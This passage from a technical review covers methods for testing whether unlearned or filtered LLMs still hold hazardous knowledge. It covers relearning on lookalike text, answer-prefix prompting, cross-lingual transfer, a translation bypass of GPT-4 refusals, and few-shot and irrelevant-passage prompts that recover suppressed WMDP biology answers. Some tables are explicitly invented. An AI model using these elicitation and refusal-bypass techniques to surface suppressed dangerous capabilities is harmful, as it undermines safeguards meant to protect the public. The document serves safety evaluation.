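*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published in February 2026, separates the pattern of an answer from the fact in it. The experiment used a Llama 2 model that was trained on TOFU's fictitious authors and then trained to forget ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. Many of the answers in the training data begin by repeating the question and put the name at the end, so most of their tokens are stock wording.

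The paper measures the average loss on the stock wording and on the name separately:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\ell_{\text{stock wording}}}{\ell_{\text{name}}}$$

This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training was suppressing the stock wording more than the names. A model that never learned the fact should have a low ratio, because it can predict wording that repeats the question fairly easily but has no basis for predicting the name. A ratio above 1 means that the name is easier for the model to predict than the stock wording, the opposite of what ignorance would produce. An evaluator who can read token probabilities can calculate this ratio for any fact whose answer has a predictable opening.

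To test this explanation, the researchers supplied the usual opening of the answer and let the model continue. This opening repeated the place and date of birth from the question, so it added no information about the name. The model produced the forgotten name in about 90% of cases. A model that had never learned the name could have completed the sentence fluently, but only by inventing one. It might guess the surname Al-Kuwaiti for someone born in Kuwait City, but only the exact full name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, counted as correct.

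This is much stronger evidence than a better multiple-choice score, because guessing can't explain it. But the experiment is small. With ten authors to forget, 90% may mean nine names, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. TOFU's answers are also unusually uniform, whereas facts that a model learned in pretraining usually appear in many different sentences, so the training may have no single pattern to act on.

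The same paper found some evidence of pattern effects in scientific text. The researchers used gradient ascent to make Zephyr unlearn a set of biology papers. They then retrained it on an imitation of one passage that kept the sentence structure but replaced key terms with unrelated words, so that enzymes became "caravans". After about 24 steps of retraining, the model answered questions on the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. However, the imitation still named the enzyme ACE, the subject of the passage, so sentence structure may not fully explain the recovery.

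A developer can weaken the effect by varying the wording of the questions used for unlearning. When the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, supplying the opening brought back 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. Retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors had restored the names after ordinary unlearning, but it didn't after unlearning with the rephrased questions.

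Many commercial services don't let users write the start of the model's answer. An evaluator can still ask about other people in the same sentence pattern to see whether the model's ability to answer such questions is damaged. For authors the model was supposed to remember, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 after ordinary unlearning, compared with 0.41 after unlearning with varied questions. If a model fails questions about unrelated people in one sentence pattern but answers them in another, filtering is a poor explanation for the failures.

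### A forgotten term in a harmless question

Suppose a library has 12 books about anthrax and 9 about beekeeping, and someone asks a model for the total. A model that never learned microbiology can still add the numbers, but one treated with RMU may fail because the word "anthrax" can push its hidden state towards the random vector used in RMU training.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues report that a single forgotten term in an otherwise harmless question can make unlearned models misbehave, even when the user isn't attacking the model. They studied RMU and its variants, as well as methods that lower the probability of an answer, including NPO. Thaker and colleagues had already found the problem in RMU models.

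Their explanation treats the term as adding a small random shift to the hidden state, with variance η in every direction. To a first approximation, the change in the model's output Δ then follows a normal distribution:

$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(0,\;\eta\,J^{\top}J\bigr)$$

Here *J* measures how strongly the output depends on the hidden state. The shift has no preferred direction, so it doesn't lead to any particular wrong answer. It is most likely to change the answer when the model only narrowly prefers the right one. Questions of medium difficulty should therefore be better for this test than very easy sums.

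Ignorance alone shouldn't make a model fail harmless questions only when they contain a suspect term, but an unfamiliar word might distract the model, and a refusal system might react to the word "anthrax" wherever it appears. The evaluator should ask each harmless question in three versions, one with the suspect term, one with an equally rare term from another field and one with an everyday word. Suppose five questions go wrong only with the suspect term and none go wrong only with the other rare term. If the two terms were equally disruptive, all five errors would occur with the suspect term about 3% of the time. The evaluator should count refusals separately, since refusal training can cause them.

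Sensitivity to forgotten terms, like broken text, is evidence of tampering but not of hidden knowledge. Finding no such sensitivity is weaker evidence, partly because the sensitivity is easy to remove. Dang, Hoang and colleagues propose adding small random noise to the hidden states on retain-set text during unlearning, which makes the model less sensitive to forgotten terms.

### Unlearning in one language

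Lynch and colleagues also tested the Harry Potter model in Spanish and Russian, using GPT-4 to translate the passages. Both the original and unlearned models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model stayed below the original. They took this as a sign that the unlearning had carried over to other languages, but noted that the original model's poor performance limited the test. When the original model already shows little knowledge of the books in a language, unlearning can't lower its score much further.

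Later studies avoid this problem by teaching a model invented facts, so that the researchers know which language it learned them in. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) learned about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset in one of five languages. The researchers then made it forget 1% of these authors by training it to prefer an "I don't know" reply to questions in one of the same five languages. The table gives results for questions about the forgotten authors, asked in the language the model had been taught in. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the meaning of the answers matches the truth.

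| Taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning nearly always worked in the language the model had been taught in, and much less well in any other. Unlearning in English transferred most widely, lowering the Turkish-taught model's score by 55 points and the German-taught model's by 41. It had no measurable effect on the model taught in Chinese, which shares neither a script nor a language family with English. Transfer from Turkish to English was weaker than the reverse, since unlearning in Turkish lowered the English-taught model's score by only about 16 points, with a wide margin of error.

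Other studies found similar patterns with different models and languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Aya-Expanse on the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of them in one language at a time. The forgetting stayed mostly in that language, with some carry-over between related languages such as English and French. Syntactic similarity predicted the carry-over better than the other similarity measures they tried. Three unlearning methods produced much the same pattern, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting also carried over unevenly in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, although the details differed between models.

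*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting transferred more strongly with Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters than in their own scripts. It also found that unlearning in several languages made forgetting more uniform across the languages left out of the training. Equal scores across languages are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

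Refusals can also vary with language. Lynch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues in which translating requests into languages with little training text bypassed GPT-4's refusals. That result is too old to be strong evidence about current models. If a model refuses a question in English but answers it correctly in another language, the correct answer shows that it has the knowledge.

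### Differences between languages without suppression

Before any unlearning, the model taught in English in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* scored 93 in English and between 10 and 15 in the other four languages. No model scored above 16 in a language it was not taught in. These models had learned the facts in one language and could not give them in another, but an evaluator who saw scores of 93 and 10 might suspect suppression.

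Part of the difficulty is producing the answer. When the researchers asked the English-taught model questions in German and told it to answer in English, its score rose from 11 to about 72. Evaluators should therefore accept a correct answer in any language and, where possible, use facts whose answers look the same across languages, such as dates.

Real facts often appear in several languages, so the gaps should usually be smaller than for TOFU. But models are generally weaker in some languages. Before any unlearning, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* gives Llama 3 a score of 0.62 in English and 0.41 in Hindi on TOFU's measure of general usefulness. Unlearning can add to these differences through side effects. When Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity on web text, unlearning in English did the most damage in Indonesian, and in four of their ten models the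 worst-affected language was not the one used for unlearning.

Filtering pretraining data can also create a language gap. A filter that searches for English key terms will usually miss a virology paper in Russian, unless the paper prints the names of viruses or laboratory materials in Latin letters. The model would then learn the facts in Russian and do badly in English, much like a model that knew them in both languages before being trained to unlearn them in English. The German-taught version of Qwen, which scored 90 in German and 16 in English, suggests how large such a gap could be.

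In this case the model does hold the facts, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that anyone had suppressed them. Tests within English can help distinguish suppression from an English-only filter. Such a filter would not explain why mentioning anthrax makes a model fail a sum, or why the model answers much better when plain descriptions replace the technical terms.

### Changing one feature at a time

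A fair test changes one surface feature and keeps the rest of the question the same. In separate versions, the evaluator can replace technical terms with descriptions, reorder the sentence or add an irrelevant paragraph. Results from translated questions are harder to interpret because translation changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure and often the script at once. Rewriting a Hindi question in Latin letters changes only the script.

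The same changes have to go into control questions on a subject that nobody had reason to suppress. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 virology questions and 200 geology questions in free-answer form, with the invented results below. The last column is the original virology score multiplied by the change in the geology score:

$$\text{expected}=\text{virology}_{\text{original}}\times\frac{\text{geology}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{geology}_{\text{original}}}$$

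| Version | Virology | Geology | Expected for virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 6% | 41% | |
| Different sentence pattern | 8% | 40% | 5.9% |
| Technical terms replaced | 24% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Russian | 15% | 22% | 3.2% |

The sentence pattern makes no clear difference. Replacing the technical terms raises the virology score to more than four times what the geology results would predict, which suggests that the terms were blocking answers. The Russian score is also about four standard errors above the prediction, but an English-only filter could explain that.

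The result for technical terms could also occur without suppression. A description such as "the virus that causes smallpox" may give away part of the answer, and virology terms may be easier to describe this way than geology terms. The best check is a model that never learned virology, because it should gain as much from any clues in the descriptions. Without one, the evaluator can have a person who doesn't know virology try both versions, or compare the gains on several other technical subjects.

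The evaluator also has to reword every question, including those the model answered correctly at first. If the evaluator rewords only the questions the model failed, the score can't fall, and a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right the second time.

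## What the model still knows about neighbouring facts

Papers about dangerous viruses also contain plenty of harmless biology, such as how vaccines work and how laboratories grow cells. Removing knowledge of the viruses is likely to damage knowledge of this harmless biology, which an evaluator can ask about openly. If a developer filtered the training data, the model's answers should improve gradually as the questions move away from the removed topic. An unlearned model may answer one harmless question well and the next with nonsense. Scattered failures like these are fairly good evidence of tampering. A steep drop in accuracy at the edge of the topic is weaker evidence, because a precise filter can also cause one.

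### Predicting the losses

Suppose a filter removes a share *r* of the documents that state some fact, and each halving of the number of documents costs the model *c* percentage points of accuracy on it. The expected loss is

$$\text{loss}=c\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-r}$$

With *c* at 3 points, the model loses 3 points if half of the documents are removed, 10 if 90% are removed, and 20 if 99% are removed. Real learning is less regular, but the formula shows why the damage should fade gradually. The share removed is close to 1 for the target facts and smaller for facts that appear more often in other kinds of document.

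The loss therefore depends on which facts appear in the same documents, even if they have little else in common. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents using a list of key terms that includes firefly luciferase, an enzyme that laboratories use as a glowing marker, and a common liquid for growing cells. Their strong filter discards any document that mentions both. A model trained on what remains should know less about the enzyme's use in laboratories than about why fireflies glow.

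Unlearning acts on the model's weights, so its side effects should follow similarity inside the model. After a small gradient-ascent step of size η on a forget-set text *f*, the loss ℓ on a neighbouring question *q* changes by about

$$\Delta\ell(q)\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(q)\cdot\nabla\ell(f)$$

where ∇ℓ lists how strongly each weight affects the loss. The product is large when the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way, which can happen even if they never shared a page. Training on the retain set protects questions that resemble the retain set. A simple question about vaccines resembles both the Wikipedia text in RMU's retain set and the biology papers in its forget set, and the training doesn't specify what the model should do with it. Small differences in wording could then decide whether the model answers normally, which would leave sharp edges.

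Refusal training targets how the model replies and should leave its knowledge of neighbouring facts intact. The model may refuse some harmless questions close to the forbidden topic, but when an evaluator gets it to answer them, it should do about as well as a model without this training.

### Losses around a filtered topic

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the prediction for filtering. The researchers trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all the models for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on the remaining articles.

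The weakly filtered model ended with a higher loss than the unfiltered model on medicine, chemistry and environment, although it had trained on those subjects slightly more. Its loss was lower on culture, geography, history and society. Removing biology therefore made the model worse on neighbouring fields and slightly better on distant ones, as predicted. However, the models are tiny, and loss on Wikipedia articles is only a rough guide to whether a model can answer questions.

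Rathi and Radford measured the same effect around medicine, with biology as the neighbouring subject. Filtering individual words and phrases left their largest models near chance on medical exam questions, but lowered scores on MMLU's biology subjects only slightly and had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. With bands as broad as "medicine" and "biology", even a model that never learned the removed facts seems to jump from near-chance to near-normal scores. An evaluator needs finer bands to see whether scores rise gradually from one subject to the other.

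O'Brien and colleagues' models should be the best evidence for hazardous biology, but their tests leave out the most informative questions. They split MMLU into two groups, one containing high-school and college biology and the other containing 53 of its 57 subjects. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both groups because these subjects overlap with the WMDP questions. Harmless questions in these two subjects are the closest to the target, and filtering should reduce the models' accuracy on them most. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects of filtering and circuit breaking on general abilities as similarly minor, and report no apparent net loss from filtering outside biology.

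Overall MMLU scores can't fill this gap, because if every subject counted equally, a fall of 10 points in both high-school and college biology would lower the overall score by only 0.35 points. Separately trained models also differ for reasons unrelated to the filter. For example, the weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and missing biology papers are unlikely to explain that gain.

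Developers can also limit the loss of neighbouring knowledge while they filter. In the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that their weak filter discarded with others that the term search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. The resulting model should know more about neighbouring facts than one whose developer simply deleted the documents.

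### Harmless questions after unlearning

RMU's reputation for precision rests mainly on broad averages. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that it lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by one point, and a later test of the version they released found a similar fall, from 58.5% to 57.4%. If every subject counted equally, a fall of that size could come entirely from two neighbouring subjects losing about 30 points each, enough to take a model from a good score in virology to the level of guessing.

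The later test, in Ko, Just and colleagues' NeurIPS paper *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), looked for harmless questions that an unlearned model can no longer answer. According to the abstract, up to 98.7% of the test cases drew irrelevant or nonsensical replies. That figure depends on how Ko and colleagues chose the questions, so it is easy to misread.

They built two sets for the RMU model. For the first, they sampled 200 texts from the WMDP biology papers, took five keywords from each, and had a language model write a harmless question around each keyword. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a text in the forget set could help answer, which left 105 of the 1,000. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant an incomplete or gibberish reply. The original model never got a 1, while the RMU model got a 1 on 45.7% of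 the questions.

For the second set, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama 2 to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Llama 2 earned the highest reward for a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and further rewards for variety. The researchers kept only the 1,627 questions that had earned the top score for a bad answer. Removing invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forget set left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. The RMU model received a score of 1 on 74 of these (98.7%).

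The 98.7% is therefore a share of questions selected because this same model had already failed them. It shows that the failures recur, but not how often the model fails an ordinary harmless question. The 45.7% is more useful to an evaluator because nobody chose those 105 questions by looking at the RMU model's answers.

Ko and colleagues tested three other methods on 161 harmless questions written around keywords from 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. The last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

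| Method | Mean score before | Mean score after | Share scoring 1 | Mean of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.4 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 4.9 |
| LLMU | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 |

The RMU model gave either nonsense or an answer about as good as the original model's, with little in between, which is the sharp edge the prediction allows for. NPO and LLMU also lowered the quality of the answers that did not collapse, so their damage is more diffuse. The comparison is loose because the RMU model was a version of Zephyr, while the other three were versions of Mistral with a different forget set.

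The RMU failures also seem to stay close to biology. Ko and colleagues say the questions found by reinforcement learning reach broader, unrelated topics, but they judged those found for RMU to be similar in meaning to the keyword questions. One harmless question that the RMU model could not answer coherently was how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry, which almost any model trained on general science text could say something sensible about.

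The study did not include a model trained without the forget set. Such a model might also have done worse than the original on some of the 105 questions, so the 45.7% can't be converted directly into a likelihood ratio. But a model that never saw that data would be unlikely to show the same split between good answers and gibberish, because models that lack a single fact mostly make up a fluent answer.

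Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the harmless questions it had failed after unlearning. Its answers improved, but harmful replies to the forget-set prompts also rose, from none to 10% with one training loss and 90% with another. The model could have learned little about drugs or weapons from the harmless questions, so it had probably kept the ability to give those replies.

They also tried adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning the original model again. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions that scored 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, although 100 of the 161 questions were in the retain set throughout. The gaps evidently differ between training runs. An evaluator should write new questions for each model, since questions that exposed gaps in one unlearned model may miss those in another.

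### Knowledge confined to removable parameters

Some developers may instead train a model so that knowledge of a topic collects in a part they can delete. Shilov and colleagues call their version of this selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts, and they switched those parts off while the model learned from a sample of the other articles. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

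The masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, and its loss on medicine, chemistry and environment lay between those of the weakly and strictly filtered models. So masking removed more knowledge of biology than strict filtering did and less of the neighbouring subjects, which widened the gap between them. The missing knowledge was still about as hard to restore as in a filtered model. When the team retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked and strictly filtered models both needed 350 steps to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology, while an RMU version needed only 50.

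An earlier method, *Gradient Routing* (2024), used a list of just 20 tokens, including "COVID", "DNA" and "cell", to collect virology knowledge in one part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After that part was deleted and the model was retrained on some virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher on the WMDP biology papers and 0.032 higher on general educational web pages. If these losses are in nats, the average token became about 17% less probable in the papers and 3% less probable on the web pages. This compares the target only with general text, so it doesn't show what happened to ordinary cell biology, which uses many of the same 20 tokens.

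Moving knowledge after a model has learned it appears harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only some of them for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into extra experts and then deletes them. Before a further clean-up step, the rest of the model still had between 30.5 and 36.6 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. A developer who describes a model's dangerous knowledge as "deleted" may therefore have deleted only part of it and treated the rest in other ways.

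### Refusals near the boundary

Epifantsev and colleagues' results support the prediction that refusal training leaves knowledge intact, since the two models they tested were about as accurate on questions they usually refused as on others. It is harder to predict which prompts a model will refuse after such training. When Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse health questions, the phrase-filtered model learned to do so without refusing other prompts notably more often, but the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

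A model that refuses many harmless questions may lack the knowledge to answer them, at least if it is small. Refusals limited to a narrow set of questions may be more informative. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If a chatbot answers routine questions about influenza and refuses only questions about a few particular experiments, something in the service can tell the two kinds of question apart. That could be a model that knows the subject or a separate detector that screens the questions, so the evaluator would still have to test the model directly on the refused questions.

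### Sorting questions by distance

To measure the losses, an evaluator can sort questions into bands by their distance from the target and compare the suspect model's accuracy in each band with an untreated model's. Suppose biologists sort 800 free-answer questions into four bands of 200 before anyone has seen a model's answers. The invented results below are for an untreated model and two suspect models, with each suspect model's accuracy as a share of the untreated model's in brackets.

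| Band | Untreated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: restricted virology | 40% | 8% (20%) | 8% (20%) |
| Near: vaccines and ordinary virology | 50% | 28% (56%) | 12% (24%) |
| Middle: cell biology and genetics | 60% | 51% (85%) | 58% (97%) |
| Far: geology | 60% | 59% (98%) | 59% (98%) |

The bracketed figures change gradually across the bands for model A but sharply between the near and middle bands for model B. An evaluator who looked only at the target band could not tell the models apart. Model A lost 22 points in the near band and 9 in the middle band, a difference of 13. Model B lost 38 and 2, a difference of 36. The standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so model B's sharp change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but establishing the exact shape of model A's gradual change would take more questions.

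The evaluator should then read the near-band answers. Even a strict filter leaves many documents that state the most common facts, so a model trained on filtered data should still know what a vaccine does but mostly lose the obscure details. If model B fails the easy questions as often as the hard ones, or alternates between good answers and gibberish as the RMU model did, filtering is a poor explanation. If it answers fluently, gets the easy questions right and misses the rare facts, a precise filter is a reasonable explanation.

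Most outsiders will have no untreated version of the same model for comparison. They can use the average of several other models with similar general scores, but those models will have their own strengths and weaknesses, so a difference of 10 points in one band would mean little. A sharp drop of 36 points would still stand out.

### Problems with the comparison

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two topics. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's subject labels, O'Brien and colleagues used school and university subjects, and Ko and colleagues used shared keywords. A question about laboratory refrigerators could be close to virology by one measure and far from it by another. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the answers could therefore make the model's performance appear to change either gradually or abruptly with distance.

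Using two measures of closeness to the target may be better than searching for the right one. An evaluator can search a public collection of web text for facts that often share a page with the target but belong to another subject, such as the handling of laboratory equipment. A second group would be questions that resemble the target in vocabulary and reasoning but rarely share a page with it, such as questions about crop diseases. Filtering should do more damage to the first group, and unlearning to the second. Nobody appears to have tested this on models whose history is known, and a public collection may differ from the text the developer used.

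Precise filters weaken the evidence further. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, filtering words and phrases consistently harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents. As developers adopt more precise filters, more models that never learned a topic will have steep edges. NPO's diffuse damage could also look like a slope, which would make suppressed knowledge appear absent.

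A precise filter also leaves the model with more of what it needs to work out the target facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and environment along with biology raised the loss on biology more than removing biology alone, so the model had been learning some biology from the neighbouring articles. Similarly, Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents. A model that never learned the target facts may therefore infer some of them if its knowledge of neighbouring facts is intact.

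The evaluator can ask for the premises separately to check whether the model could have inferred the target answer. If the model states them correctly and other models of similar ability can derive the answer from them, its correct answers on the target are not evidence of suppression. If it knows the premises but can't draw a conclusion that those other models draw easily, missing training documents are unlikely to explain the failure.

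## Examples and source passages supplied in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, an evaluator shows a model several solved questions before asking a new one. Five solved virology questions can't teach the model the answer to a sixth unless they happen to contain it, so if such examples sharply raise its virology score, the simplest explanation is that the model already knew the answers. An open-book question comes with a passage that states the answer, so it tests whether a model can use a fact it has just been given. A model that never learned virology should be able to do this, so if it fails, the cause is something other than missing knowledge.

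The evidence on solved examples is mixed. In the most direct comparison available, models that had never learned the biology scored higher when given examples than models whose knowledge had been suppressed. Failing open-book questions, where the prompt includes the source passage, is a better sign that someone altered the model, but it does not show that the model ever learned the facts.

### What else solved examples change

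Examples in a prompt teach the model the answer format. The RMU version of Zephyr that Jang and colleagues tested answered with a valid letter on 95% of a 100-question sample of MMLU, but on just over a third of the WMDP biology questions. Examples that only taught it to answer with a valid letter could raise its biology score from 14% to 30%, even if it recalled nothing new.

Examples also discourage refusals, because they show question after question being answered. O'Brien and colleagues saw this in two small chat models built by another group, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained examples of harmful requests being answered, the filtered model was on average substantially more likely than the unfiltered one to comply with a new request. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for behaviour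 that only requires a certain style of reply.

Examples may also help a model exploit shortcuts in the answer options. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted a model's internal representation of the prompt until it answered 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same adjustment to the test. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even for the filtered models, but not on cloze questions. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options, since biological knowledge would have helped in both formats. Solved examples in a prompt could have a similar but weaker effect.

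Finally, an example can accidentally reveal an answer. Two questions about the same virus may share a key fact, so the evaluator should leave out examples that overlap with the question being asked.

### Results with solved examples

O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions, held out from the test, in the prompt and ran the test three times. The unfiltered model scored highest, the filtered models came next, and the circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered model scored lowest. An evaluator who took a high score with examples as a sign of suppressed knowledge would have suspected the filtered models before the circuit-broken ones.

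The order was the same without examples, at 43%, 34% to 35% and 29%. The result therefore shows only that the examples failed to lift the circuit-broken models above the filtered ones, not that the filtered models gained more from the examples. The examples may not have helped the circuit-broken models enough because 16 solved biology questions contain a lot of the text that circuit breaking acts on, which could disrupt the model further.

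O'Brien and colleagues also used an automated search to find prompt text that made the models answer correctly. With this text, the circuit-broken models did better on average than the filtered ones, as the simple argument predicts. This fits the retraining results, which showed that the circuit-broken models still had the biology knowledge, so solved examples were just a poor way to elicit it.

Circuit breaking also made the filtered models score lower with examples, as it had without them.

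In 2024, Doshi and Stickland used five solved examples at a time, from MMLU subjects other than biology. The table shows the five cases in which these examples raised the score more than any other change they tried in the prompt. In the last column, each unanswered question gets 25% credit, the score expected from a guess.

| Model and method | Questions | Subject of the examples | Overall score | Accuracy when answered | Score with guessing credit |
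|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | MMLU biology | School physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 47.2% → 53.5% | 28.5% → 38.8% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | MMLU biology | College chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 31.6% → 49.2% |
| Llama 3, RMU | MMLU biology | Jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 28.7% → 40.4% |
| Llama 3, RMU | WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
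| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 28.9% → 33.0% |

On the WMDP questions, the gains shrink to 2 and 4 points after this correction. Picking the best of 42 changes could produce most of these remaining gains by luck.

The gains on MMLU biology are harder to dismiss because they remain at 10 to 18 points after the correction. The models were also correct on a larger share of the questions they answered, whereas translation had usually lowered that share. The examples must therefore have done more than restore the answer format, but they may have helped a damaged model with questions on any subject. Unlearning had raised the Zephyr model's perplexity on ordinary web text from 7.9 to about 2 billion, a sign of severe general damage. Without its scores on other subjects, nobody can tell how much of the gain was specific to biology.

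Jang and colleagues repeated the five-example test in 2025 with solved questions from WMDP biology itself. They tested two versions of Zephyr, one unlearned with RMU and the other with ELM, the method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that rewards fluent text about the erased subject. Without examples, both versions scored 30.2% by letter, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Jang and colleagues concluded that the examples were not effective at recovering knowledge from either version.

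That conclusion would have been wrong for the ELM model. Its score rose to 57.3% when an irrelevant passage with no biology in it was placed before the question. The filtered models scored only about 40% on the same questions, so the ELM model had clearly kept much of the knowledge. The same passage had almost no effect on the RMU model, which scored 30.7%. A small gain from examples is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

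The subject of the examples may also matter. Examples on the suspect topic could trigger the suppression, while examples on another subject could only show the model how to answer. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether the subject makes a difference, and an evaluator should try both kinds.

### Subtracting the gain on control facts

To separate recalled facts from the other effects, the evaluator can measure how much the same examples help with facts the model cannot know. Suppose there are 400 questions about real viruses and 400 about invented ones, and the evaluator asks all of them with and without examples. In this invented case, the score on the real viruses rises from 28% to 44%, and the score on the invented ones from 26% to 31%. The excess gain is

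$$G=(44-28)-(31-26)=11\text{ points}$$

No model can recall facts about invented viruses, so the 5-point gain on those questions must come from the answer format, fewer refusals, shortcuts or luck. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the excess gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72+0.44\times0.56+0.26\times0.74+0.31\times0.69}{400}}\approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 points. An excess of 11 points is 2.4 standard errors above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. The examples probably did bring out some knowledge, but the amount is very uncertain.

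The evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same data by comparing the answers to each question with and without the examples. Suppose the examples turn 22% of the answers about real viruses from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. For invented viruses, suppose they turn 13% from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong. The gains are still 16 and 5 points, but the standard error of the 11-point excess falls to about 3.4 points, because most answers stay right or stay wrong and so add no noise.

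The control questions have to be on the suspect topic. The RMU model's format problem was mostly limited to biology, so examples that fixed it could raise the biology score by 16 points and leave a geology score almost unchanged. With geology as the control, an evaluator would mistake those 16 points for recovered knowledge. Questions about invented viruses would be a better control because they should cause the same format problem and benefit from the same fix.

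Control questions should also contain the same shortcuts as the real questions. In WMDP biology, for example, the longest option is often right. If the evaluator writes control questions with options of equal length, a model that learns from the examples to pick long answers will gain only on the real questions. A reference model that never learned the material avoids this problem because it can answer the same questions as the model under test. The evaluator then subtracts the reference model's gain from the tested model's gain.

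Free-answer questions need less correction, because examples from another subject can't help a model guess an obscure name. The evaluator can also read the earlier answers to see whether the model refused, wrote nonsense or named the wrong protein.

Even with good controls, only a positive result is informative. The circuit-broken models stayed below the filtered ones with 16 examples, and the ELM model gained little from five, although other methods brought out knowledge in both. A model without the knowledge would show an excess gain near zero, but these models might have shown the same.

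### Background text about the topic

An evaluator can supply general information about the subject instead of solved questions and see whether the model adds details of its own. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues gave the unlearned Harry Potter model either the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series, then repeated the test in which GPT-4 grades the model's continuations of short passages. GPT-4 gave a full point to a continuation with a name or detail unique to the books, a fifth of a point to one with typical themes such as wizards, and nothing to the rest.

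Without the added text, the unlearned model averaged 0.09 and the original model about 0.39. Both the opening lines and the summaries raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed the gap between the two models. Lynch and colleagues, who had tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, took this as evidence that the added text had brought back knowledge that was not in the text itself.

However, the summaries name Hermione, Ron, Hogwarts and Voldemort, and the longer one also names Dumbledore. A model that had never read the books could copy these names into its continuation. The grader was told to ignore references already in the prompt, but if it was given the passage without the summary, a copied name would have earned a full point. Copying would also explain why the gap narrowed, because the original model already used such names without a summary.

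The unlearned model's score also rose modestly when the prompt only urged it to recall the books. Such a prompt contains no plot and few names to copy, so encouragement may also explain part of the gain from the summaries.

A stricter version of the test would count only names and details that appear nowhere in the supplied text. If the model reads a summary of the first book and then correctly names a minor character from the fifth, it can't have copied the name. The test would then be similar to a free-answer question, except that the summary would encourage the model to answer.

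### Questions asked with the answer supplied

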